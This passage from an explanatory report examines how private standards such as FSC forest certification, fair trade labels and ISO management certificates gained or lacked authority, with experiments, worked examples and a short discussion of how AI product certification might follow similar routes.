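Bartley finds that competition made the industry-backed schemes stricter, contrary to the fear that each side would undercut the other. The FSC changed too, introducing group certificates, under which an auditor visits only a sample of the members' forests. It also simplified audits for forests under 100 hectares and for larger ones with little logging.

The two sides did not, however, end up with the same rules. In the United States between 2008 and 2016, the FSC added requirements faster than SFI, mostly on ecological matters such as clearcutting and stream protection. SFI's stricter rules tended to concern matters such as worker training and public education, which companies might pay for anyway. On community benefits and land tenure, the FSC dropped some requirements and moved closer to SFI.

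The existence of a rival may affect the FSC's authority as much as the rival's rules do. Some retailers and manufacturers adopted policies that favoured PEFC. When a buyer accepts either label, a forest owner who rejects the FSC can choose PEFC without losing that buyer. Competition therefore weakened the FSC's influence over individual owners, even as it brought far more forest under some kind of private rules.

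### Which forests have certificates

In 2001 the FSC covered 22 million hectares, or about 1% of the world's forest designated for production or multiple use. By 2012, according to Bartley, it covered more than 160 million hectares, about 7.5% of eligible land. PEFC was larger, at roughly 11%, which would be about 235 million hectares on the same base. The two shares can't simply be added, because a forest can hold both certificates.

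Most of this growth was outside the tropics. In 2005, certificates from all the schemes combined covered 56% of forest land in Western Europe and 28% in North America, but only a small share in most developing countries. The FSC did more in the tropics than its rivals, yet in 2002 almost two-thirds of its certified area was in Europe, and very little was in Africa and Asia.

Cost is part of the reason. An audit team charges much the same in fees and travel for a small forest as for a large one, so a small producer pays more per log. Bulkan (2020) found that small producers in the north hold two-thirds of the certified area belonging to smallholders. They can generally afford FSC certification because they have buyers who want certified wood, better-organised groups and, in some cases, state subsidies. Tropical producers also often start further from meeting the standard. By 2002 this had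 led to proposals for intermediate stages, so that buyers could support a forest that was improving but had not yet qualified.

Timber certification also doesn't influence people who clear forest for farming. Partiti (2021) reports in *Private Processes and Public Values* that agriculture caused 51% of the world's loss of tree cover between 2000 and 2015, and forestry 26%. A rancher who burns a forest to graze cattle has no timber to sell, so it makes no difference to him whether Home Depot would have bought it. Even if the FSC had certified every logging company in the tropics, it would not have addressed agriculture, the largest cause of forest loss.

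### Failures of oversight

In 1990, before the FSC existed, the Rainforest Alliance issued one of the earliest forest certifications to the teak plantations of Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company on Java, as a model of sustainable and socially responsible forestry. According to Bartley, violence between the company's armed guards and villagers had become impossible to ignore by 2001, when the Rainforest Alliance suspended the certificates. Auditors were still considering whether to restore them when another villager was killed. Several of the forests eventually regained certification after the company disarmed its guards and agreed to share production with residents, but villagers still had little control over the land.

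The case gives some support to both defenders and critics of certification. A private certifier suspended a large state company's certificate, and the company made real changes to win it back. But the suspension came more than a decade after the first approval, and the company's use of armed force had a long history on Java.

Bartley also found that FSC certification grew quickly but shakily in China, and suggests that high standards may be easier to put into practice under repressive governments. If so, certified area is a poor guide to whether local people accept how a forest is run, because auditors who consult residents may hear few complaints where complaining is dangerous.

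Other critics have focused on the certifiers. Earthsight, an investigative campaign group, accused the FSC of failing to act against the bodies that had certified problem companies in Ukraine. The FSC replied that it suspends or terminates certificates when it can substantiate wrongdoing, and expels the holder in extreme cases. That reply covers forest companies but not the certifiers that should have noticed the problem, even though the power to accredit certifiers is supposed to be the FSC's main safeguard.

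Greenpeace had promoted the FSC from its early days, but Greenpeace International left in 2018, saying it no longer had confidence that the FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection for forests. The label's value to a retailer depends partly on who vouches for it, so a shop that buys certified wood to avoid protests gets less protection once a leading protest group has withdrawn its support. In 2005, Gulbrandsen thought the evidence on whether certification improves the forests themselves was still thin.

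### What timber laws do with a certificate

Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, observed that forest certification was voluntary in name but increasingly mandatory in practice, and that it was gradually becoming linked to government regulation. The EU Timber Regulation, which took effect in 2013, is an example of that link. It bans illegally harvested wood and requires businesses that first place timber on the EU market to carry out due diligence by finding out where the wood came from, assessing the risk that it is illegal and reducing that risk.

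A business can use a certificate as evidence in that assessment, but the certificate alone does not fulfil the duty. Supporters of certification wanted it to count for more, and an article in the trade journal TTJ, written ahead of a review due in early 2016, called for clearer and more uniform recognition of its contribution to due diligence. The law also influenced the private schemes, as both the FSC and PEFC revised their standards after the EU, the United States, Australia and other importers banned illegal timber.

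Partiti argued that a ban on illegal wood was too narrow because only about half of tropical deforestation between 2000 and 2012 involved illegal clearing. A government that wants more farmland can make the clearing legal. He proposed that the EU require due diligence against all deforestation, legal or illegal, and set criteria that private standards would have to meet to be useful to importers. He thought companies' own promises would not be enough because few made clear whether "deforestation" included legal clearing.

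The EU adopted a law of this broader kind in 2023. It covers wood and farm products such as beef, soy and palm oil, and bans goods from land deforested after 2020, even if the clearing was legal. As before, an importer may use a certificate to help assess risk, but must still carry out its own due diligence and remains liable if the goods break the rules.

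## How did fair trade and ISO certificates spread by different routes?

Fair trade spread through shops, where its label lets people choose coffee, tea or bananas from growers who get better terms of sale. ISO certificates spread through purchasing departments, which asked suppliers for them, and most shoppers have never looked for one. Forest certification combined the two routes, because campaigners pressed brands that shoppers knew, and those brands then pressed their suppliers.

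The fair trade label raises sales, but certified farmers may sell only a small part of their crop on fair trade terms. More than a million organisations have obtained ISO certificates, although these provide much less assurance about the holder's results than the fair trade label does.

### How fair trade pays farmers

A group of humanitarian organisations developed fair trade certification to link poor farmers with sympathetic shoppers in richer countries. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) describes its main terms. An importer of certified coffee must pay at least the minimum price or the market price, whichever is higher. The importer also pays a premium on every pound, and the farmers' cooperative votes on how to distribute or invest it.

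*Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) reports that the minimum price for Central American coffee rose to $1.40 a pound in January 2011 and the premium to 20 cents. Importers therefore owed $1.60 a pound when the market price was $1.00, and $2.20 when it was $2.00. The minimum protects farmers when prices collapse, and the premium adds a little to the price in any year.

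Importers must also sign contracts of at least a year and offer credit before the harvest, up to 60% of the contract's value. The rules forbid forced and child labour and restrict hazardous chemicals. Coffee growers must generally be small family farmers in a democratically run cooperative. The cooperative receives the premium and lets hundreds of farms share one certificate, but the membership requirement excludes farmers who have no cooperative to join.

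The first fair trade label, Max Havelaar, appeared on coffee sold in the Netherlands in 1988. Groups in other countries started their own labels, so a cooperative that exported to several countries could face several sets of rules. In 1997 the national groups formed Fairtrade Labelling Organizations International (FLO), based in Bonn, which wrote common standards. A common logo followed in 2002. The national groups continued to license the label in their home markets.

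By 2012 the system included over 1.3 million farmers in seventy countries. Shoppers spent more than $6.6 billion on certified goods in 2011, and FLO estimated that about $103 million in premiums reached farming communities in 2012. That is less than two cents for each dollar spent, although it leaves out whatever farmers gained from the minimum price.

### What the label does to sales

Surveys suggested enormous demand for fair trade. In one from 2006, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for fair trade coffee. Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, so Hainmueller and colleagues wanted to know what people did with their own money.

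Researchers ran two experiments in 2008 and 2009 in 26 New England stores of a large American grocery chain. The stores sold coffee beans from self-service bins, and the researchers picked the two best-selling certified coffees, a French Roast and a cheaper blend. They paired stores with similar sales and neighbourhoods, then randomly chose one store in each pair to display a fair trade label on those two bins for four weeks. The other store displayed a label of the same size and colour that gave only the coffee's brand name. The stores then swapped labels for another four weeks. The researchers also took down the other fair trade notices in the bulk section.

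Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher under the fair trade label. The estimate was 13% for the blend and 8% for the French Roast, though the latter is less certain. Sales of a darker French Roast without the label, probably the closest substitute, fell by about 9%. Total sales of bulk coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could be due to chance. So the label clearly led some customers to switch coffees, which helps certified farmers as much as new customers would, but it may not have brought the shop much new business.

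In the second experiment, all the stores displayed a fair trade label, but half at a time also raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and told customers that the higher price supported fair trade. Sales of the French Roast hardly changed when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the blend dropped by about 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. From past promotions, the researchers estimated that a price rise of this size would normally cut sales of these coffees by roughly a third. The fair trade message therefore seems to have made French Roast buyers more tolerant of the higher price but to have had almost no effect on buyers of the blend. The French Roast result is imprecise, though, and a fall of about 12% would also fit the data.

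These conditions favoured an ethical label. About a quarter of the people living around the stores had a graduate degree, roughly three times the national share, and each experiment lasted only about two months. Even so, many customers would choose the labelled product only if it cost no extra.

Retailers seem to have understood this. The chain had not charged more for certified coffee than for similar uncertified coffee, and Hainmueller and colleagues report that this was common among large American coffee sellers. The farmer's share of the retail price is so small that a shop can absorb the extra cost.

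### How free entry can eat up the gain

A fair trade certificate lets a cooperative offer its whole crop at the fair trade price, but no buyer has to take it, and farmers benefit only from the coffee that sells on fair trade terms. FLO has set no limit on how much coffee may be certified. De Janvry and colleagues argue that farmers will therefore keep joining until the average gain from joining is close to zero.

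Suppose each farm in a valley grows 1,000 pounds of coffee a year, and fair trade buyers want 20,000 pounds a year at a premium of 20 cents a pound. They buy the same amount from every certified farm. Certification costs 4 cents for each pound a farm grows, even if that pound isn't sold as fair trade.

| Certified farms | Pounds each sells at the premium | Premium income per farm | Certification cost per farm | Gain per farm |
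|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | $200 | $40 | $160 |
| 50 | 400 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| 100 | 200 | $40 | $40 | $0 |

Buyers pay $4,000 in premiums in every row. Certification costs use up $800 of that with 20 farms and all of it with 100. Raising the premium doesn't solve the problem. If buyers paid a premium of 30 cents a pound on the same 20,000 pounds, farms would have a reason to keep joining until there were 150, and the gain would again be zero.

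The paper puts the same idea in a formula. The net benefit per certified pound is

B = s × (ρ + max(0, p_f − p)) − c

where s is the share of certified coffee that sells on fair trade terms, ρ is the premium, p_f is the minimum price, p is the market price and c is the cost of certification. With free entry, the expected value of B falls to zero. If the minimum price or the premium goes up, s has to come down.

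To test this, de Janvry and colleagues used the records of a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. The association sometimes split a single delivery from a cooperative and sold part of it as fair trade and part as ordinary coffee. This let the researchers compare prices for the same beans. Otherwise, the label could have looked more valuable than it was if fair trade coffee was better coffee.

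Buyers paid what the rules required. In 2001, when the world price had collapsed, fair trade coffee fetched over 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee. But although all of the association's coffee was certified, it sold only 13% on fair trade terms in the worst of the crisis, and never more than 28%. Averaged over all its certified coffee, the extra income for the whole period was 4.4 cents a pound. Producers have had to pay for certification themselves since 2004, at about 3 cents a pound. After that cost, the average gain for the whole period was 2.5 cents a pound, and from 2005 to 2009 the association lost 1.2 cents a pound.

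A typical coffee-growing household gained an average of $20 to $53 a year from fair trade, depending on how much of the gain the cooperatives passed on. The association's average price fluctuated almost as much as it would have without fair trade, and more than twice as much as it would have if the whole crop had sold on fair trade terms.

The records come from one association, although the share it sold as fair trade is close to the few estimates for the world market. The cause of the low sales in the crisis years is also somewhat uncertain. De Janvry and colleagues blame new entrants, but importers may also have cut back when fair trade coffee cost twice as much as ordinary coffee. Either would leave farmers with certified coffee they could not sell as fair trade. Free entry explains why the problem would persist even if demand grew.

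Fair trade was easier to join than the FSC, so joining was worth less. Limiting entry would make a place in the scheme more valuable, but it would also shut out many farmers who are as poor as those already inside and give applicants a reason to pay somebody for a place. The FSC had the opposite problem in the tropics, where its standard was so demanding and expensive that few small producers could enter.

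### The Fair Trade USA split and company schemes

Fair Trade USA, which ran certification in the United States, left FLO at the end of 2011. De Janvry and colleagues quote its aim to "extend the benefits of Fair Trade to millions more farmers and workers". The international rules already allowed plantations for crops such as tea and bananas. Fair Trade USA opened its coffee label to large estates with hired workers and to small farmers outside cooperatives, but kept the same price rules.

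There was a good argument for the change, because a labourer on an estate may be poorer than a cooperative member who owns land. A coffee company could also put the label on more of what it already bought. The cooperatives objected that estates would take their customers, which was a reasonable worry because many already could not sell most of their certified coffee. FLO later set up its own branch in the United States, which left shoppers there with two fair trade labels that most could not tell apart.

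Companies also built their own schemes. Starbucks has had its own coffee-buying standards, C.A.F.E. Practices, since 2004. Whole Foods created a "Whole Trade" label. Cadbury's best-known chocolate bar carried the Fairtrade mark in Britain from 2009, but in 2016 its owner, Mondelez, announced that it would move the brand to its own programme, Cocoa Life. In 2017 the British supermarket Sainsbury's replaced the mark on some of its tea with the words "Fairly Traded". Under that plan, farmers' groups would have to apply to a body set up by Sainsbury's to spend the premium, and African producer groups protested at losing control of the money.

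An in-house scheme can reach suppliers who don't qualify for an outside label, and the company can fit it to its own supply chain. But the company writes the rules and can change them. Once shoppers trust the brand, the outside label adds less, and the body that issues it has little leverage over the company. The fair trade organisations had much less authority over a chocolate maker with a famous name of its own than over importers who wanted to use the label.

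### What an ISO management standard requires

ISO 9001 is a standard for managing quality, and ISO 14001 is the equivalent for environmental effects. Both set out how an organisation should run itself, without setting a level of performance it has to reach.

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) describes how companies were certified in the 1990s to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. A company wrote a manual setting out its quality policy and its procedures for activities such as purchasing, design, production and inspection. An outside certifier then audited the company. The process took from nine months to over two years and cost an average of $187,000 in 1996. The certificate usually lasted three years.

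The certificate covered a company's procedures, not the quality of its final product. An umbrella maker could qualify if it had a sound procedure for finding leaks, recording them and correcting the cause, and the auditor enforced no limit on how many umbrellas leaked.

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, has the same structure. A company works out how its activities affect the environment and which laws apply, sets its own targets, assigns responsibility for them, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. It must commit to obeying the law and to improving. But the standard sets no emissions limits, so two paint factories can both be certified even if one pollutes far more than the other.

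These general requirements made the standards easy to spread, because a bank, a hospital and a steelworks can all document their procedures but could never share a limit on defects or pollution. Because the standards set no performance level, ISO also avoided the kind of dispute that split the FSC's Swedish working group, where landowners and reindeer herders disagreed about what should happen in the forest.

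### How countries agree on a standard

ISO's members, the national standards bodies, send experts to a technical committee (TC 176 for ISO 9001), which drafts the text. Many of the experts work for companies, consultancies and certifiers, which can spare them the time. Each national body gathers comments from its own committee at home and decides how to vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the countries participating in the technical committee's work vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, whatever its size.

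A country that already has a written standard has an advantage when an international one is created. The British Standards Institution published a quality standard, BS 5750, in 1979, and ISO based the first ISO 9000 standards on it in 1987. British firms already held about 6,000 certificates to the older standard, so Britain had trained auditors and experienced companies from the start. In September 1993, according to Guler and colleagues, Britain held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 ISO 9000 certificates, or about 60%. By the end of 1998 it had twice as many, but its share had fallen to 22% because other countries were catching up. China went from 35 certificates to 8,245 in the same period.

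ISO revises its standards slowly, so a supplier can plan around the same requirements for years. ISO launched a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026 (Wright 2026, *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard*), eleven years after the last full revision. A new edition of ISO 14001 is also in use, and the German certifier DQS received accreditation for it in August (DQS 2026).

### What trade rules add

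An ISO standard also has a legal advantage over most private labels. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless the standards would be ineffective or unsuitable. If a regulation follows such a standard and serves a legitimate purpose, such as safety, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another government can still challenge the regulation, but has to overcome that presumption.

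Under trade law, a campaign group's label may not qualify as an international standard. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the organisation behind one labelling standard was not an international standardising body, because countries could join it only by invitation. The FSC doesn't admit governments at all. In the early 1990s, trade law pushed Austria to drop a compulsory timber label and move towards funding a private one. Trade law helps ISO more directly by giving governments a reason to use ISO's text in their own rules.

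The agreement does not require anyone to get an ISO 9001 certificate. It covers government rules about products and how they are made, and a standard for running a whole organisation does not fit that description well. A separate WTO agreement, which binds only the governments that have signed it, covers public purchasing. It directs public buyers to base their technical specifications on international standards where they exist.

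Europe did more to spread ISO 9000 in practice. The European Community adopted the standards while preparing its single market for 1992, and for some regulated products an audited quality system became part of the approval process. Guler and colleagues write that certification became essential for many businesses in Europe and for foreign firms that wanted to work with them.

### How customers spread the certificates

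The early push for ISO standards came from the energy, defence and telecommunications equipment industries, where the state was often the customer, the producer or both. In the mid-1990s the US Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and other US agencies decided to accept ISO certificates from their suppliers. Agencies in many other countries came to require them from contractors.

Large companies did the same. In a 1991 survey of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland, more than half required certified supplies. The best-known case for ISO 14001 is the car industry, where Ford and General Motors told their suppliers in 1999 to adopt the standard within a few years. A parts maker that sold most of its output to Ford could hardly refuse, whatever its managers thought of ISO.

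Guler and colleagues tested how far such pressure explained the spread between countries. They followed the number of ISO 9000 certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998, and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences such as culture or legal tradition would not distort the result. Four things went with more certificates in the following year:

- a larger share of government spending in the economy
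- more investment by foreign multinationals
- strong trade ties with countries that already had many certificates
- exports and imports of the same kinds of goods as countries with many certificates.

Trade ties had the largest estimated effect. If a country's exposure to certified trading partners rose by 10%, it had about 7% more ISO certificates a year later. Rivalry may also lead firms to seek certification. A Thai electronics firm, for example, may want a certificate because its Malaysian competitors have one, even if none of its customers has asked for it. A country's output of technical publications on quality and production made no clear difference. Firms seem to have responded more to customers and competitors than to engineering expertise.

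The study uses government spending to measure public buyers' demands, which is crude because that spending includes teachers' salaries as well as defence contracts. The effects of government spending and of trading in similar goods were no longer statistically significant under a simpler method, but the results for multinationals and trade ties held under both methods. National totals also can't show whether a particular supplier certified because a particular customer wanted it to.

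*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries and found that certification spread partly from customers to their suppliers in other countries. A firm that starts exporting may therefore pick up management practices from the country it sells to.

Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011), who studied how international management standards spread, cite earlier research in which governments and companies hindered adoption as well as helping it. In the 1990s Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox certified suppliers themselves using criteria based on ISO's, and some multinationals proposed that suppliers simply report their own compliance. Motorola's scheme resembled the chocolate makers' in-house schemes, but it still encouraged ISO certification, because a supplier that had already done the work for Motorola could use a formal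 certificate to win other customers.

Firms give a more flattering account of why they adopt standards. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a 2025 survey of 861 users of standards in general. Quality and safety were their main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and supplier requirements also kept the standards in daily use. Managers may sincerely value the standards, but few would tell a survey that they adopted one only because a customer required it.

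### How many certificates there are

The latest ISO Survey, *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), counts valid certificates at the end of 2025. It is published by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. The previous year's figures come from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025).

| Standard | Certificates, 2024 | Certificates, 2025 | Sites covered, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | 1,474,118 | 1,611,729 | 2,419,972 |
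| ISO 14001 | 676,232 | 739,390 | 1,246,566 |

Both standards appear to have grown by about 9% in a year, but the survey has not measured growth reliably. The count for ISO 9001 fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, to 837,978, then rose by three-quarters in 2024. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, warns that the 2023 figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Certifiers used to report voluntarily, and ISO's *Strong growth in energy and food management system standards* (2015) explained that totals changed when certifiers joined the survey, left it or reported differently.

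The 2024 figures came from a different source, an online certificate database run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), Global ACI's predecessor. Starting in October 2024, the forum required accredited certifiers to upload their certificates. Part of the jump that year therefore reflects better records, as may some of the growth in 2025.

The survey also leaves out certificates from certifiers that no recognised body has accredited. Some of these look just like accredited ones, and IAF (2024) estimated that its database was detecting about 20,000 fake certificates a year. People probably wouldn't forge so many unless buyers asked for certificates, but the forgeries also suggest that some buyers check only the logo.

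### What each route rewards, and where AI products fit

Shopper labels such as fair trade work for causes that people care about and can understand in a few seconds. They work best when the labelled product sits next to a similar one at the same price, as with the coffee bins. They put less pressure on companies than ISO certificates do, because a coffee brand without a label loses some sales, while a parts maker without a certificate may lose its main customer.

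Business buyers favour certificates that save them work. A purchasing manager with 500 suppliers can't inspect them all, and a certificate offers a quick way to screen them and some protection from blame if one later fails. For this purpose, a supplier only needs to have passed a recognised audit. The manager may never ask whether certified suppliers perform better, so a certificate can become compulsory in practice while the evidence for its benefits is still mixed, as it was for ISO 9000 in the 1990s.

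Most AI certificates so far follow the business route. Airship (2026), which sells customer-experience software to other businesses, described its certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's AI management standard, partly as a way to "streamline procurement". The same reasoning applies to software that screens job applicants, drafts medical notes or answers a bank's customers, because the buyer is an organisation with purchasing and legal departments and a list of questions for suppliers.

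Talking toys, companion apps and image generators are more like fair trade coffee, in that a label could influence the people who buy them. A parent choosing between two similar toys might well pick the one with a child-safety label if it costs about the same. A label is less likely to influence someone's choice of a general chatbot, because people can notice differences in ability for themselves and may care about those more.

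The closest match to fair trade would be a scheme that guaranteed a minimum wage and a premium to the people who label training data. If any labelling firm could join, the scheme could soon certify far more workers than AI developers were willing to hire on those terms. Each firm would then pay to certify all its staff but sell only some of their work at the higher rate.

The most advanced general models reach both consumers and businesses, so either route is possible in principle. But Ford could demand ISO 14001 certification because it had many parts makers to choose from. A bank that wants one of the most capable models has only a few developers to buy from, so a developer that refuses certification may lose very little.

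## Which conditions decide whether a private standard gains authority?

Most explanations begin with what a firm loses by refusing the standard. A parts maker that refused ISO 14001 risked losing Ford as a customer, but so many of Home Depot's suppliers refused FSC certification that the retailer could hardly drop them. Researchers agree that such losses matter, but disagree about what else a standard needs. Some see a standard as a club that firms join when membership benefits them. Others expect firms to leave as soon as membership stops benefiting them, unless they have come to accept the scheme's right to make rules. Still others emphasise that governments can make a private standard worth following by writing it into a law or a purchasing policy.

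### Why people accept a private rule-maker

*Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (Cashore, 2002) examines how a scheme that bypasses the state can gain the authority to make policy. It uses organisational sociology's distinction between pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy, three grounds on which people accept an organisation.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a sawmill owner supports the FSC because certified wood sells better. If the owner supports the FSC because it seems the right way to look after forests, its legitimacy is moral. Cognitive legitimacy is the most durable kind, because people take the organisation for granted and don't seriously consider doing without it.

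Purely pragmatic support for a standard should disappear when the reward shrinks, so what firms do then can help distinguish it from other kinds of support. Mondelez moved Cadbury's best-known chocolate bar from the Fairtrade scheme to its own programme, which suggests that its support for Fairtrade had been largely pragmatic. The test is less reliable when a firm stays, because leaving may be expensive.

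In a paper reprinted by the Munk School of Global Affairs, Bernstein and Cashore argue that a scheme needs more than pragmatic support to last, because any rule-maker sometimes decides against a member's immediate interests.

There is less agreement on how a scheme earns deeper acceptance. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, propose seven criteria, adapted from democratic theory, for judging whether a scheme deserves acceptance. Four concern whether its rule-making includes the people affected, treats them fairly, seeks consensus and is open. The other three concern results, namely how widely firms follow the rules, whether the rules suit the problem and whether anyone enforces them. An outsider can check most of these from membership lists, minutes and audit records. However, meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee that firms will accept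 a scheme.

Democratic procedure may also matter less than it once did. The FSC had no mandate from any state, so it stressed that everyone with a stake in forests could take part. Later schemes copied its design, and in 2004 the ISEAL Alliance, an umbrella organisation for social and environmental standard-setters, put much of that design into a code of good practice. In *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, Dingwerth (2017) argues that newer schemes rely less on democratic arguments because private rule-making is now familiar enough not to need a special defence. Many newer schemes also work in areas that governments already regulate, where they justify themselves by helping to meet goals that governments have agreed on.

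Dingwerth's evidence suggests that an AI standard written today, with laws already in force, may gain more authority from helping companies meet those laws than from copying the FSC's three chambers. However, he studied how organisations justify themselves, so his evidence doesn't show that companies or campaigners have stopped caring about having a say in how standards are set.

### The recruitment dilemma

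Bernstein and Cashore limit their theory to non-state market-driven systems, which ideally have five features:

- They do not get their authority from a state, even if governments helped to pay for them.
- Companies, campaigners and others make the rules together and revise them as they learn.
- Their authority comes from the choices of buyers and sellers along the supply chain.
- They try to change markets by tackling a problem that firms would otherwise have little reason to address.
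- They check compliance and attach consequences to failure.

A private standard is harder to establish when companies can gain by ignoring it. Companies readily adopt a common file format because each benefits when its software works with everyone else's. But when a standard requires months of safety testing, a company that skips the tests saves money while its competitors pay for them.

Such a system develops in up to three phases. In the first, it attracts firms that already meet most of its requirements, such as the Oregon timber company Collins Pine, which wanted to distinguish itself from heavily criticised competitors. These firms are easy to recruit, but joining changes little about how they operate because they were already behaving well. In the second phase, the system tries to win over the rest of the industry. In the third, nearly everyone in the industry accepts it as the proper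 place to settle disputes. Members still argue over the rules, but not over whether the system should make them.

In the second phase, the firms still outside would have to change more to comply than the first members did, so they will join only if the rules become easier or the rewards larger. But campaigners want stricter rules, because they have seen the first members comply without much trouble.

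Suppose ten producers sell the same product. Complying with a new standard would cost the first producer 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Buyers pay each certified producer a reward of 4, and a producer joins if the reward at least covers its cost, so the first four join. If cost also measures how much a producer has to change, these four make 10 of a possible 55 units of change, and the six that stay out are furthest from the standard.

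| Rules | Reward | Penalty for staying out | Producers that join | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Half as costly | 4 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Half as costly, and buyers value the label less | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| One and a half times as costly | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Original, with a campaign against non-members | 4 | 3 | 7 | 28 |

If the managers relax the rules until compliance costs half as much, the eighth producer's cost falls from 8 to 4, and eight producers join. If campaigners instead get rules that cost 50% more than the original ones, only two remain. In this example the easier rules produce more change overall, even though each of the original four members does half as much. Campaigners could reasonably accept that trade, but it depends on buyers continuing to pay 4 for a weaker label. If buyers notice the difference and pay only 2, the scheme returns to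 four members and achieves half of what it did under the original rules.

Campaigners can also leave the rules alone and make staying out more expensive, as Bernstein and Cashore expect them to do in the second phase. In the last row of the table, bad publicity costs each non-member 3. Joining is now worthwhile for any producer whose cost is 7 or less, and the scheme achieves more than under any other option. A rival label could undo this if its rules cost half as much and buyers and campaigners treated the two labels alike, because every producer would then do better by choosing the rival. The industry schemes in forestry had roughly this effect on owners who disliked the FSC.

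Bernstein and Cashore think this arithmetic leaves out what people learn from each other. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying timber from plantations or old-growth forests. After long discussions, some activists concluded that fast-growing plantations could reduce demand for wood from elsewhere, and the FSC came to accept responsible logging in old-growth forests. In the numerical example, a similar discussion might reveal a way to lower every producer's cost without weakening the rules.

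A scheme that reached the third phase would escape the dilemma because, with nearly every firm in the legitimate market as a member, it could tighten its rules without leaving members at a disadvantage to outsiders. Bernstein and Cashore propose that, to get there, a scheme needs forums where each side can present and criticise expert evidence, and must give weaker participants a reasonable chance of influencing the outcome.

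In 2007 no scheme had fully reached the third phase, in which campaigners stay and fight for better rules from inside. Bernstein and Cashore drew on more than 230 interviews and 21 country studies, mostly about forestry, but did not set out to test their argument. Events since then suggest that the second phase can last a long time. Dingwerth reports that the ISEAL Alliance called its 2012 annual conference "Beyond the 10 Percent" because many of its members saw about a tenth of the world market as a ceiling. The FSC was still below that level, and it moved further from the third phase when Greenpeace International left in 2018.

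### What members get from joining

Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, use the economics of clubs to explain membership of environmental schemes. A golf club offers something that many people can enjoy at once but that it can deny to outsiders. A scheme's good name works the same way, since all members can use the logo and non-members can't. To get this club benefit, members mainly have to comply with the rules, which usually costs them much more than the fees.

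A company trying to build the same reputation alone is less believable because it can rewrite its promises whenever it likes, as Google did when it removed its list of forbidden AI applications. A club's rules are usually harder for any one member to change, and members share the work of making the logo known.

The benefit also depends on the size of the club. More members make a logo more familiar, but if every firm belonged, the logo would no longer identify the better ones. Some schemes therefore offer several levels, such as the Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings of LEED, an American scheme for green buildings. In the example of the ten producers, a lower level could admit the fifth to the eighth while the first four kept a stricter certificate, as long as buyers could tell the two apart.

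Potoski and Prakash identify four problems a club must solve. Somebody must pay to set it up, although others will share the benefits. Firms must have enough reason to join, and members must follow the rules. Finally, customers, investors or officials must reward members, because even an honest and well-run club has nothing to offer firms if these outsiders praise the scheme but buy just as readily from non-members.

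To stop members from breaking the rules, a club can audit them, publish information about them and punish violations. Punishment works best against firms that cheat deliberately. A small supplier that joined because a customer insisted may lack the staff or knowledge to comply, and may need help more than punishment.

Buyers and firms must also trust the club not to change its rules opportunistically. Buyers may suspect that the sponsors will quietly weaken the rules once the label has a good reputation, while firms may fear that the sponsors will tighten them once members have spent too much to leave. This would be especially difficult for an AI standard, which needs frequent rewriting to keep up with the technology. A developer that had built its testing around the standard would want to know who could change it and how quickly.

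The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run voluntary programmes that illustrate how rewards and membership are related. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, compared three of the most prominent:

- The 33/50 programme began in 1991. A company joined by writing a short letter that promised to cut its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals, by any amount. The EPA sent it a certificate of appreciation and made no effort to see whether it kept the promise. The agency invited about 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 participants joined.
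- Performance Track gave members a low priority for routine inspections and lighter reporting and permit requirements, but had stricter conditions for entry. After eight years it had about 550 facilities.
- Project XL offered the most and demanded the most. Its membership was about one twenty-fifth that of 33/50.

The programmes with the best rewards had the fewest members. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the political risk an agency takes when it gives favours to businesses it is supposed to regulate. The agency screens businesses more carefully as the favours become more valuable, and the better rewards were too small to make up for the added demands.

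These were government programmes, and a private body doesn't face the same political risk. But a private body with a valuable label has a similar reason for caution, because a scandal at one member can damage the label for all. The comparison also shows that a long membership list is poor evidence of authority. The 33/50 programme was the largest of the three, yet its members lost nothing if they ignored their promises.

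### Which actors make the rules, and when

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal place public and private schemes on a triangle according to who governs them, with states, firms and NGOs at the corners. A company's own code belongs at the firms' corner, while the Forest Stewardship Council lies between firms and NGOs because governments can't join.

Abbott and Snidal argue that good regulation requires independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry out the rules, and that a single kind of actor rarely has all four. Companies know their own products and can change them, but they can't oversee themselves independently. A campaign group may be independent, but it can't reorganise a factory or retrain a model. A scheme that combines several kinds of actor can fill these gaps, though it has to settle their disagreements. Companies have more bargaining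 power than their partners because they can often start their own scheme if they dislike the terms, as the American forest industry did.

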